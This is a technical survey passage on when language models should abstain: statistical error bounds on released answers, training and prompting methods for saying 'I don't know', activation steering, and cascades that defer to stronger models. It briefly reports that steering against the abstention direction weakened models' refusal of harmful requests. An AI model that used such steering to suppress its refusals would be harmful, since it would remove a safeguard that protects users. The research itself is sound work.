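*COIN* (Wang, Duan et al., 2025) avoids the correction by requiring every stricter threshold to pass too. In the table, 0.95 and 0.90 pass but 0.80 fails, so the developer stops and keeps 0.90. Statisticians call this fixed-sequence testing. It works because the developer can choose a threshold whose true error rate is over the limit only if the first such threshold passes, and that threshold is tested once, with at most a 5% chance of passing. The first threshold in the sequence needs at least 59 answers, because a smaller sample can't establish a 5% limit at 95% confidence even if it contains no errors.

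More held-out data also helps. At the same observed rate of 3%, 1,200 released answers would bring the bound down to about 4%.

### CIC and its results

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, July 2026) presents this procedure for language models under the name CIC. CIC accepts any confidence score. The guarantee assumes that the model and its settings stay fixed and that held-out and new questions are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. If no threshold passes, CIC reports that the target is unattainable.

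Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They used semantic entropy from ten samples as the confidence score. They randomly split each question set in half 100 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. The table gives the coverage with the exact bound for some of the models, averaged over the splits in which CIC found a threshold.

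| Model and question set | Error rate when answering everything | Coverage at a 5% limit | Coverage at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 8.8% | 62% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 11.5% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 16.3% | 24% (no threshold in 34 splits) | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CommonsenseQA | 16.8% | 66% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 39% | 61% |
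| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 4% (no threshold in 86 splits) | 13% |

The third and fourth rows start from nearly the same error rate, but under a 5% error limit, coverage is 24% in one and 66% in the other. When the score ranks answers badly, the procedure meets the limit by answering very few questions.

The type of bound also matters. Dong and Shinnou tried a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate. For 9 errors in 300 answers, it gives 10.1% instead of 5.2%, and establishing a 5% limit with it takes 600 answers without an error. On TriviaQA, no threshold met that limit under this bound for six of the seven models in any of the 100 splits.

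The average error rate on the test halves stayed under the limit in all but two of the settings where CIC found a threshold using the exact bound. Both exceptions were at the 5% limit, with models for which CIC rarely found a threshold. Vicuna-13B averaged 5.5% on CommonsenseQA over the 14 splits that produced a threshold, and Vicuna-7B had 5.7% on TriviaQA in the only split that produced one. The error rate in the calibration half was probably unusually low by chance in those splits.

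Dong and Shinnou's experiments also go beyond what their theorem covers. The theorem uses the Bonferroni correction and a list of thresholds fixed in advance. In the experiments, they dropped the correction and cited fixed-sequence testing. But their published algorithm tries every held-out score as a threshold and keeps the most permissive one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. This may make little difference with large held-out sets, but a developer with only 300 marked answers should use the correction or stop at the first threshold that fails.

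### Errors per answer and errors per question

CIC limits the share of wrong answers among those the system releases. *Conformal abstention*, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues define it, limits the chance that a question draws a wrong answer at all. A question that the system declines counts as a success. The two quantities have a simple relation:

chance of a wrong answer per question = coverage × selective risk

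If a system's wrong answers are limited to 5% of all questions and it answers only a fifth of them, up to 25% of the answers it gives may be wrong. Two products could therefore both advertise a "5% error guarantee" even though one allows up to 5% of its answers to be wrong and the other allows up to 25%.

The conformal rule is easy to compute. Let N be the number of held-out questions, including those the system would decline, and k the number of wrong answers it would release. The developer takes the most permissive threshold that satisfies

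(k + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next question as if the system were going to get it wrong. With 1,000 held-out questions and a 5% limit, the system may release up to 49 wrong answers. All four thresholds in the invented example pass easily, since the loosest gives 21/1,001, or 2.1%.

The rule can be this lenient because raising the threshold never adds a wrong answer, so k changes in only one direction. Selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold increases, as in the ten-answer example, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that this can make Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold search fail.

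The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over the held-out sets a developer might have drawn, so a developer with an unlucky set may have an error rate above the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore give versions that hold with high probability, but these require wider margins.

The method kept the error rate within the limit when tested with Google's Gemini Pro on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, where many answers are long. The confidence score was how many of ten extra samples the model itself labeled as matching its main answer. The system abstained much less often on the long answers with this score than with the answer's log-probability. The two scores did about equally well on TriviaQA.

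Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the error rate among released answers is more useful than the error rate per question, because anyone can see whether the system answered. That is true for someone deciding whether to believe an answer, but the rate per question suits a system owner who wants to limit the total number of people misled.

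In their method the user fixes the coverage, and the procedure returns a lower bound on the share of released answers that are right. Leaving out small corrections for sample size, the bound is

share of right answers released × accuracy / coverage

Suppose a model answers 60% of the held-out questions correctly, and a threshold that gives 50% coverage keeps 75% of those correct answers. The bound is 0.75 × 0.60 / 0.50 = 90%. This is not quite a guarantee, because the proof uses the accuracy measured on the held-out questions as the true accuracy. With 300 questions, a measured accuracy of 60% could easily be off by five points.

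Xu and colleagues paired the method with a score computed from changes in the model's hidden states, and tested it on six question sets at coverages from 10% to 90%. On average, 75% of the released answers were right. Their score ranked answers better than eight other scores, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.86 for the small model Gemma 3 4B. But it was trained on marked answers, and the main comparison was with scores that had no such training.

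### When new questions differ

All these guarantees fail if new questions differ from the held-out ones in ways that affect errors. For example, if a company calibrates its assistant on last year's support tickets and then launches a new product, the bound still applies to tickets like last year's but doesn't cover questions about the new product.

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studies the problem for question answering systems that may receive questions from outside their training domain. A model can be just as confident on these questions while making more errors, so a threshold that kept errors acceptably low on the training domain can let through too many wrong answers.

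A more recent approach tries to make the confidence score itself hold up better. Heng and Soh (2026), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to decide between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the model is right and that it is wrong. The best possible score for an input x is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c describes how inputs are distributed when the model is right and p_w how they are distributed when it is wrong. For any given share of right answers lost, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones.

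Nobody knows the two distributions, so Heng and Soh approximate them with distances. They store the model's internal representations of training examples in two groups, those it got right and those it got wrong. A new input gets a high score if it is close to the first group and far from the second. They combine this score with one based on the classifier's outputs.

On photographs and six altered or harder image sets, the best combination had an average AURC of 0.050, against 0.084 for the highest class probability. The gap between the classifier's top two raw outputs, which uses no distances, achieved most of that gain on its own, with an AURC of 0.057. The method helped very little on text. For a small language model that classified Amazon reviews, the shift raised the AURC of the highest class probability from 0.122 to 0.139, and the best new score had an AURC of 0.136 after the shift.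 Heng and Soh leave generative language models to future work. Their method also gives no error bound, so a developer who expects a shift still needs marked answers from the new setting.

A bound on the error rate covers only the errors that the marking procedure detects, so faulty marking can also break the guarantee. In the CIC tests on TriviaQA, an answer counted as right if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked this kind of automatic marking by hand on 100 answers from Temporal Sequences. A common measure of word overlap misjudged 45 of them, while asking the model to rate the similarity, with a suitable cut-off, misjudged 4. From this they calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, on average, which is as large as the entire error rate allowed under a 5% limit.

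### Groups that one threshold treats unequally

A system can meet its overall error limit and still give some users far more wrong answers than others. Suppose 80% of released answers are to easy questions, with an error rate of 3%, and 20% are to hard ones, with an error rate of 30%. The overall rate is 8.4%, which satisfies a 10% limit. If half of the released answers were to hard questions, the overall rate would be 16.5%, even with the same error rate on each kind of question.

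Raising the threshold can make groups less equal. Jones and colleagues reported in 2021 that abstention can widen the gap in error rates between groups. This can happen when confidence ranks answers well for one group and badly for another. Grimbly's multilingual test showed a similar imbalance, with confidence ranking answers much better in English than in the African languages. A stricter threshold shared by all the languages would probably remove English errors much more efficiently.

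Salem and colleagues found that when the mix of groups shifted moderately, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded its limit in up to 47% of their trials. Their remedy, HG-CRC, sets separate thresholds for a hierarchy of groups, for example all questions, then each subject, then each level of difficulty within a subject. The system starts with the narrowest group that contains the question. If that group has no certified threshold, or the answer's confidence falls below it, the system tries the next broader group. It abstains if the answer meets no group's threshold. The Bonferroni correction accounts for all the groups at once.

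On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B had no violations in 500 trials, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B abstained on every question, and Llama still exceeded the limit in some cases. The results also depend on choosing the right groups. When Salem and colleagues removed the difficulty levels on ARC-Challenge, violations returned to 11%, the same as with a single threshold.

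Small groups are the main practical obstacle. Salem and colleagues required at least 30 held-out examples per group, but even zero errors in 30 answers gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the error rate, before any correction. An owner who wants a 5% limit for every group may need to mark hundreds of answers in each.

### Testing a frozen threshold on new cases

Another way to avoid the correction for multiple thresholds is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it once on another. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) presents READY, a framework from the company Scale AI that uses this method to decide when an AI agent may act without human review.

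The case study is an audit of hospital records. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether kidney injury developed within 48 hours of a CT scan. If its stated confidence reaches the threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise a clinician reviews the case. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c · a + (1 − c) · h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a the agent's success rate on those cases, and h the reviewers' success rate on the rest.

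Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agents on 750 cases. They used 375 cases to choose each agent's threshold, aiming five percentage points above the target reliability to allow for luck. Then they froze the threshold and tested it on the other 375. A threshold qualified only if the 95% lower bound on the agent's reliability reached the target, here 76%. Across a range of targets, 95% of thresholds chosen with the margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

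GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target. It did not qualify because the test uses the lower bound of that estimate, which was 72.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 both qualified, and their accuracy without review was almost identical on the first set, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But Sonnet 5 needed review on 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 39.2%, mostly because Sonnet 5's confidence was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence values, which left so few possible thresholds that the only one meeting the raised target sent every case to review.

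All these figures assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time. Nobody measured that rate, and the cases that reach reviewers may well be harder than average. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right on only 68% of the cases sent to them, but GPT-5.6-Luna would need them to be right on 89%.

Qualification applies only to the exact system tested. READY requires a new test after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kinds of cases it receives. An owner who adjusts the threshold after seeing the second set of results needs a third set of cases to test the new threshold.

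## Training a model to abstain, or filtering its answers

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged and use a confidence score to filter its answers. A developer can instead train the model to say "I don't know". Trained models make far fewer errors than the models they started from, but much of that gain comes from more accurate answers rather than from abstaining. Filtering the answers of an equally accurate model works about as well, and the developer can still adjust the filter's threshold.

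### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced a version that uses supervised examples. The developer runs the model on questions with known answers, then trains it to express doubt on the ones it got wrong. In one form, the target response is the correct answer followed by "I am unsure"; *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses a plain "I don't know". Zhang, Diao and Lin found that the behavior carried over to tasks outside the training data. A weakness is that the labels describe what the model knew before training, so they become outdated as the model changes.

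Reinforcement learning needs no such labels. The model responds to each training question several times, a grader scores the responses, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The usual reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) raised the reward for an abstention to 0.

Suppose the model responds to a question twice, abstaining once and answering wrongly once. Under the usual reward, both responses score −1, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under TruthRL's reward, the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer −1, so training makes abstaining more likely. In a larger group, abstaining scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is Chow's rule with λ = 1.

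Wei and colleagues tested the rewards on Llama 3.1 8B with CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model retrieved documents. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
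| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

Rewarding accuracy alone produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. TruthRL more than halved the wrong answers and still raised the number of right ones. R-Tuning was less predictable. With Qwen2.5-7B and no documents, it cut wrong answers from 61% to 11% on average over four question sets, but also cut right answers from 23% to 10%. In the same setting, TruthRL gave 13% wrong answers and 19% right ones.

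### What a single score hides

Wei and colleagues score each model by subtracting its share of wrong answers from its share of right ones. TruthRL raised Llama's score on CRAG from 5.3 to 37.2. But this score depends on how often a model abstains as well as on how well it chooses when to abstain.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to illustrate the problem. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first gets fewer wrong (0.05% against 8%), but the second gets more right (72% against 4.95%). These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

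Any single score over all questions must assign a value to abstentions. An abstention counts as a wrong answer in accuracy, as a right answer in the error rate, and as halfway between right and wrong in accuracy minus the error rate.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the methods' error rates at matched coverage. Training fixes a model's coverage, so they adjust the filter's threshold until it releases as many answers as the trained model gives.

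### Better answers or better abstentions

At the same coverage, a method can have a lower error rate for two reasons. It may produce fewer wrong answers, or it may be better at withholding the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues separate these exactly:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

- c is coverage, and r(c) is selective risk at that coverage.
- r₀ is the share of questions that the starting model gets wrong when it answers all of them.
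- G_ans is *answering ability*: the number of wrong answers that the method turned into right ones, minus the number of right answers it turned into wrong ones, divided by the number of questions answered.
- G_dis is *distinguishing ability*: the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

The equation comes from counting the errors that remain, which are those the starting model made, minus the net number corrected, minus the number withheld. Dividing each by the number of answered questions gives the three terms. The factor (1 − c)/c is needed because G_dis is a share of the withheld questions, while risk is a share of the answered ones. A filter doesn't change any answers, so its G_ans is zero.

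Zhang and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA show how this works. TruthRL gave the model a coverage of 72.7%. For every 1,000 questions, the rounded counts are:

| | TruthRL | Filter using semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the starting model | 398 | 398 |
| Wrong answers among the 273 withheld | 235 | 237 |
| Wrong answers corrected, net | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong answers among the 727 released | 118 | 161 |
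| Selective risk | 16.2% | 22.1% |

The filter was slightly better at choosing what to withhold, and TruthRL's whole advantage came from the 45 corrected answers. Across nine pairings of three small models with three factual question sets, distinguishing ability averaged 84.64% for semantic entropy and 84.29% for TruthRL. TruthRL's answering ability was positive in all nine pairings and averaged 5.07%.

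The comparison depends heavily on the choice of filter. Normalised token probability had an average distinguishing ability of only 59.47%, and P(True) had 74.84%. In the TriviaQA example, 43.75% of the answers withheld using token probability were wrong, compared with about 40% if answers had been withheld at random. Comparing TruthRL with token probability alone would have suggested that TruthRL was much better at identifying its own errors.

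The equation scores each withheld question by whether the starting model answered it correctly. If the model learned the right answer during training but still withheld it, the question counts as correctly withheld. The near-tie in distinguishing ability therefore doesn't show how many of the declined questions the trained model could have answered correctly.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

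If abstention training helps by improving a model's answers, a developer can get the same benefit by training for accuracy alone and adding a filter. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They trained each model with the usual reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 otherwise, then fitted a probe to its hidden states. For comparison, they trained the same starting models on the same questions with R-Tuning, TruthRL and a more recent reinforcement-learning method, UCPO. The table gives the average selective risk over the nine pairings, with each row measured at the coverage of the method named in that row.

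| Coverage matched to | That method | Filter on the starting model (entropy) | TAPS (entropy) | TAPS (probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

With the probe, TAPS had an average risk 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning, 9.4 points lower than UCPO and 1.5 points lower than TruthRL. The TruthRL figure also includes two versions with different rewards for abstaining. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on the model without their special training.

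TAPS and TruthRL nearly tied. TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its lead came from Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models built to reason at length before answering. Its risk was 5.05 points lower on average on that model and 0.3 points higher on the other two. All three models are small, and the tests used short factual questions without retrieval, so the ranking could differ for larger models or longer tasks.

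Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every pairing, but it often made Llama's token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at ranking answers. The probe was more stable because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. A developer who retrains a model will probably need to refit the filter too.

### Adjusting how often a trained model abstains

The stronger argument for a filter is that a developer can change its threshold at any time, while a trained model's coverage is fixed. In principle, the reward for abstaining sets that coverage. If the reward is a for abstaining, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 should therefore produce three very different models, with thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

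Zhang and colleagues trained all three, and the models hardly differed. Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of the TriviaQA questions. In eight of the nine pairings, coverage differed by no more than five points. In the ninth, Llama answered more questions when abstaining earned more. In a wider test, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for an error. Coverage dropped sharply at −0.9, and higher rewards had little further effect.

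Part of the cause may be the way reinforcement learning compares a group of responses to the same question. If all of them attempt an answer, a larger penalty for answering lowers every score equally and leaves the comparison unchanged. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point this out about their own training in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. The penalty affects what the model learns only when the group contains both answers and abstentions.

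Adding a filter to a model that already abstains restores only some of the control, because the filter can withhold more answers but cannot recover those the model never wrote. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a TruthRL-trained Qwen3-8B. On two of the three question sets, the combination matched and sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, while TAPS did better near the trained model's full coverage. Training a model to abstain may therefore still help a system that answers only its safest questions.

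### Training the filter

A developer can also train the filter. Terven and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. They had the model answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times each and marked the 8,000 answers. They then trained a small add-on to the model to predict from the question and answer whether the answer was right. They compared its scores with ordinary P(True) from the untrained model, calibrating both on 500 further questions.

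The test used required confidence levels of 0.65 and 0.85. At a required level τ, a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ and an abstention scores zero, which corresponds to Chow's rule with a threshold of τ. Averaged over the two levels, the trained filter raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced errors among the released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

Nearly all of the trained filter's extra coverage came at the 0.85 level, where it released 20.9% of the answers and the untrained filter released only two of 2,000. Of the answers the trained filter released at that level, 11.3% were wrong. At the 0.65 level, both filters released about 40% of the answers, but the error rate was 16.2% with the trained filter and 23.0% with the untrained one.

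The gain came from better ranking. The filter's AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.85. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 marked answers only to recalibrate the original score, the results hardly changed.

The trained filter did badly on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. It still ranked answers better than the untrained filter, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. But Terven and colleagues had calibrated it only on TriviaQA, and it released too many wrong answers. At the 0.65 level, where an error rate above 35% loses points, 45.7% of its released answers were wrong. Its average score over both levels was −0.012 per question, better than the untrained filter's −0.031 but worse than the zero it would have scored by always abstaining.

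Some of that loss came from the marking, which required an exact match with a listed answer. Using ChatGPT for help, a reviewer checked 150 responses from the two question sets and found that 40 marked wrong were right. Correcting these marks raised the NQ-Open score to −0.004, with a margin of error that includes zero, so the filter may be no worse than always abstaining, but there is no evidence that it is better.

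Terven and colleagues also trained the model itself to abstain, using four reinforcement-learning set-ups with three runs each. The best set-up averaged 0.009 points per question on TriviaQA, compared with 0.042 for the trained filter and 0.024 for the untrained one. Results varied so much between runs that no difference among the set-ups was reliable. These models were also hard to control. In the two set-ups examined, raising the required confidence from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about two points. Each run used just 504 questions, so the experiment is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. Still, the twelve runs took almost 24 hours, compared with under two for the filter's three.

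### The case for building abstention in

A model trained to abstain needs only one generation and no extra component, whereas semantic entropy needs extra samples and a probe needs access to the model's hidden states. This training can therefore make sense for a company whose customers see only text, especially if the same level of caution suits them all.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps most of these advantages without fixing the coverage in advance. The method trains the model to state a confidence with each answer and to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The reward comes directly from the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). The system's owner then chooses the confidence threshold.

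During training, the method pools the answers to a batch of questions and sorts them by stated confidence. Each right answer earns a weight α and each wrong one loses it. For an answer that ranks r-th from the bottom among N,

α = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

With ten answers, the weights range from 0.1 for the least confident to 2.93 for the most confident. The AURC weights errors in the same way, because an error at the top of the ranking counts at every coverage level. In the earlier ten-answer example, the errors ranked fifth, eighth and tenth, so their weights were 0.85, 0.34 and 0.10. Their sum divided by ten is 0.128, the AURC calculated before. Only errors contribute to the AURC, so Luo and colleagues added the matching reward for right answers to give the model more to learn from.

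They compared this with training for accuracy and with training for accuracy and calibration together. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on questions that require combining several facts and tested on similar ones:

| Training | AURC | Accuracy on the most confident 10% | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 46.0% | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.56 |
| Accuracy and calibration | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.05 |
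| Selective prediction | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.24 |

The calibration-trained model's probabilities were far more accurate, but its most confident answers were wrong more often. To separate how well confidence ranked answers from how accurate the answers were, Luo and colleagues compared the three trained models on questions that all of them got right or all of them got wrong. The accuracy-trained model's average confidence was 1.00 when right and 0.98 when wrong. For the model trained for selective prediction, the averages were 0.89 and 0.52.

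On six unfamiliar question sets, accuracy training worsened the AURC from 0.44 to 0.47, while the new method improved it to 0.41. Luo and colleagues used the model's stated confidence for this comparison, and accuracy training can make stated confidence less reliable even when it improves the answers. TAPS did best with a probe refitted after training, so its results are compatible with these.

Despite these gains, the model could answer few questions under a strict accuracy target. Luo and colleagues set a target of 75% on medical exam questions, where the model got under 60% right overall. It could answer only 3.0% of the test questions, and 78.9% of those answers were right. The calibration-trained model answered 1.4% and missed the target, getting 72.2% of those answers right. These shares amount to about 38 and 18 answers, too few to compare the two models reliably.

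### Asking for caution in the prompt

A developer who can't train the model can still change its instructions. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a prompt that described when to abstain made models abstain more often without greatly reducing how often they answered questions they should answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, gave the model a scoring rule in the prompt: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Under this rule, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right exceeds 70%. They also instructed the model to state its confidence and gave it five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The prompt only describes the scores, and the model never receives them.

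Zong and colleagues asked the model for a best guess after each abstention, to see whether the answer it withheld was right. Their score is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. A model that withholds every wrong answer and no right ones scores 1, and one that abstains at random scores about 0. The table compares I-CALM with a threshold on the model's stated confidence at the same coverage on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts.

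| Model | Coverage | Errors among answers: threshold | Errors among answers: I-CALM | Abstention score: threshold | Abstention score: I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 57.1% | 51.5% | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Zong and colleagues report that the abstention score improved by 28.7% on average. Most of the improvement comes from Llama, whose score rose by 78%. Gemini's rose by 16% and GPT-5 mini's fell by 8%, so a plain threshold worked better for that model.

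I-CALM was more dependable than simply telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. That instruction cut GPT-5 mini's coverage to 29% and Llama's to 0.2%. Asking the model to state its confidence seems to prevent such large drops. When Zong and colleagues removed that part of I-CALM, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%.

The models do not appear to calculate from the payoffs when to answer. Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 in a version of the prompt without the principles. At a penalty of 100, a model that maximised its expected payoff would answer only when more than 99% sure, but the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. Changing the reward for abstaining had a much larger effect. A developer can therefore use the payoffs to make a model more cautious, but cannot rely on them to set a particular confidence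 threshold.

### Steering a model's internal activity

With access to a model's internal activity, a developer can also push it towards abstaining while it runs. The developer averages the hidden states for unanswerable questions, subtracts the average for answerable ones, and gets a direction v. Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the hidden state h as the model writes:

h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, computed such directions from questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises. They then extracted the component that the three had in common and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B.

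On subjective, ambiguous and time-sensitive questions, where abstaining is often appropriate, steering raised the abstention rate from 0–44% to 88–98%. But it had nearly the same effect where abstaining made no sense. On small talk, for example, the rate rose from 8–14% to 64–90%. To "Hey man, what's up?", the steered Llama replied that there was no prior conversation or context. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, it replied that there was no record of any such person, though the answer is Cleopatra.

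Lim and colleagues mainly tested steering on answerable questions that the models normally attempted, and it stopped 88% to 93% of the attempts on TriviaQA. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), full-strength steering with directions from single question sets made models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Steering this strong lowers coverage almost regardless of whether the model knows the answer. In Lim and colleagues' tests, steering in the opposite direction also weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests, so a developer who adjusts abstention this way needs to test refusal too.

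Intervening only when the model shows signs of recognising that something is wrong works better. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models on maths problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact. Although the prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, the models did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise they invented the missing fact or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

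Many of these failures occurred even though the models had detected that the problem was unsolvable. By the end of the reasoning, a probe on the hidden states could tell solvable from unsolvable problems with an accuracy mostly above 80%. When Liu and colleagues interrupted models that were repeating their reasoning and asked for an answer, the models gave a correct "I don't know" at some point in more than half of the cases.

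Their remedy monitors the hidden states during reasoning and encourages the model to abstain when those states indicate the problem is unsolvable. Abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. The models also stopped sooner, and the weakest used less than half as many tokens on the unsolvable problems.

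## Deferring to a stronger model after a first answer

When a model abstains, or a filter withholds its answer, the user gets nothing, even if a stronger model could have answered. A *cascade* runs a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one only if the first answer looks doubtful. Viola and Jones used the idea in 2001 to speed up object detection in photographs, and FrugalGPT, a 2023 system that chained commercial language models, made it popular for text.

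With the models arranged from cheapest to most expensive, the procedure is:

1. Run the first model and compute a confidence score for its answer.
2. If the score reaches that model's threshold, return the answer and stop.
3. Otherwise run the next model on the original question and repeat. The last model's answer goes to the user whatever its score.

A *deferral curve* plots the cascade's accuracy against the share of questions it defers. In the earlier example, the fifth, eighth and tenth most confident of the ten answers were wrong. We can add a stronger model that gets every question right except the third and the eighth. A call to the cheap model costs 1 unit, and a call to the strong one costs 10. The cascade defers the least confident answers first.

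| Questions deferred | Right answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 11 |

Deferring one question matches the strong model's accuracy at a fifth of its price. Deferring six gives 9 right answers, more than either model gets alone, because the cascade still keeps the cheap model's correct answer to the third question. Deferring everything costs more than calling the strong model directly, because it adds the price of the cheap model. Random deferral would on average raise the number of right answers in a straight line from 7 to 8 as more questions are deferred, so a confidence score is useful only if its curve lies above that line.

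### The best rule for two models

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out which questions a two-model cascade should defer. Let p₁ be the chance that the weak model's answer is right, p₂ the chance that the strong model's would be, and c the cost of calling the strong model, measured in errors. If c is 0.1, the owner would pay for up to ten calls to avoid one error. Keeping the first answer has an expected loss of 1 − p₁. Deferring has an expected loss of 1 − p₂ + c. Deferring is therefore better exactly when

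p₂ − p₁ > c

An owner who can't quantify how bad errors are can instead limit the share of questions that are deferred. Under mild conditions, every such limit corresponds to some value of c, so the rule has the same form.

This rule depends on the strong model's chance of being right as well as the weak model's confidence. Suppose the weak model has a 0.4 chance of being right on each of two questions, while the strong model has a 0.9 chance on the first and 0.45 on the second. With c = 0.1, only the first question is worth deferring, because deferring it raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.5, while deferring the second raises it by only 0.05. A threshold on the weak model's confidence would defer both or neither.

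The loss from a wrong decision is the distance between p₂ − p₁ and c. Deferring the second question loses 0.05, while keeping the first loses 0.4. A deferral rule can therefore make many mistakes on questions where the two models are about equally good and still perform well, as long as it defers those where the strong model is far better.

### When the weak model's confidence is enough

A threshold on p₁ gives the best possible deferral curve if ranking questions by p₁ gives the same order as ranking them by p₁ − p₂. The simplest case is a strong model that is equally reliable on every question. If the strong model is always right, the rule becomes Chow's, with c as the penalty for a rejection. The two rankings also match when the strong model's reliability varies, as long as its advantage shrinks steadily as the weak model becomes more confident.

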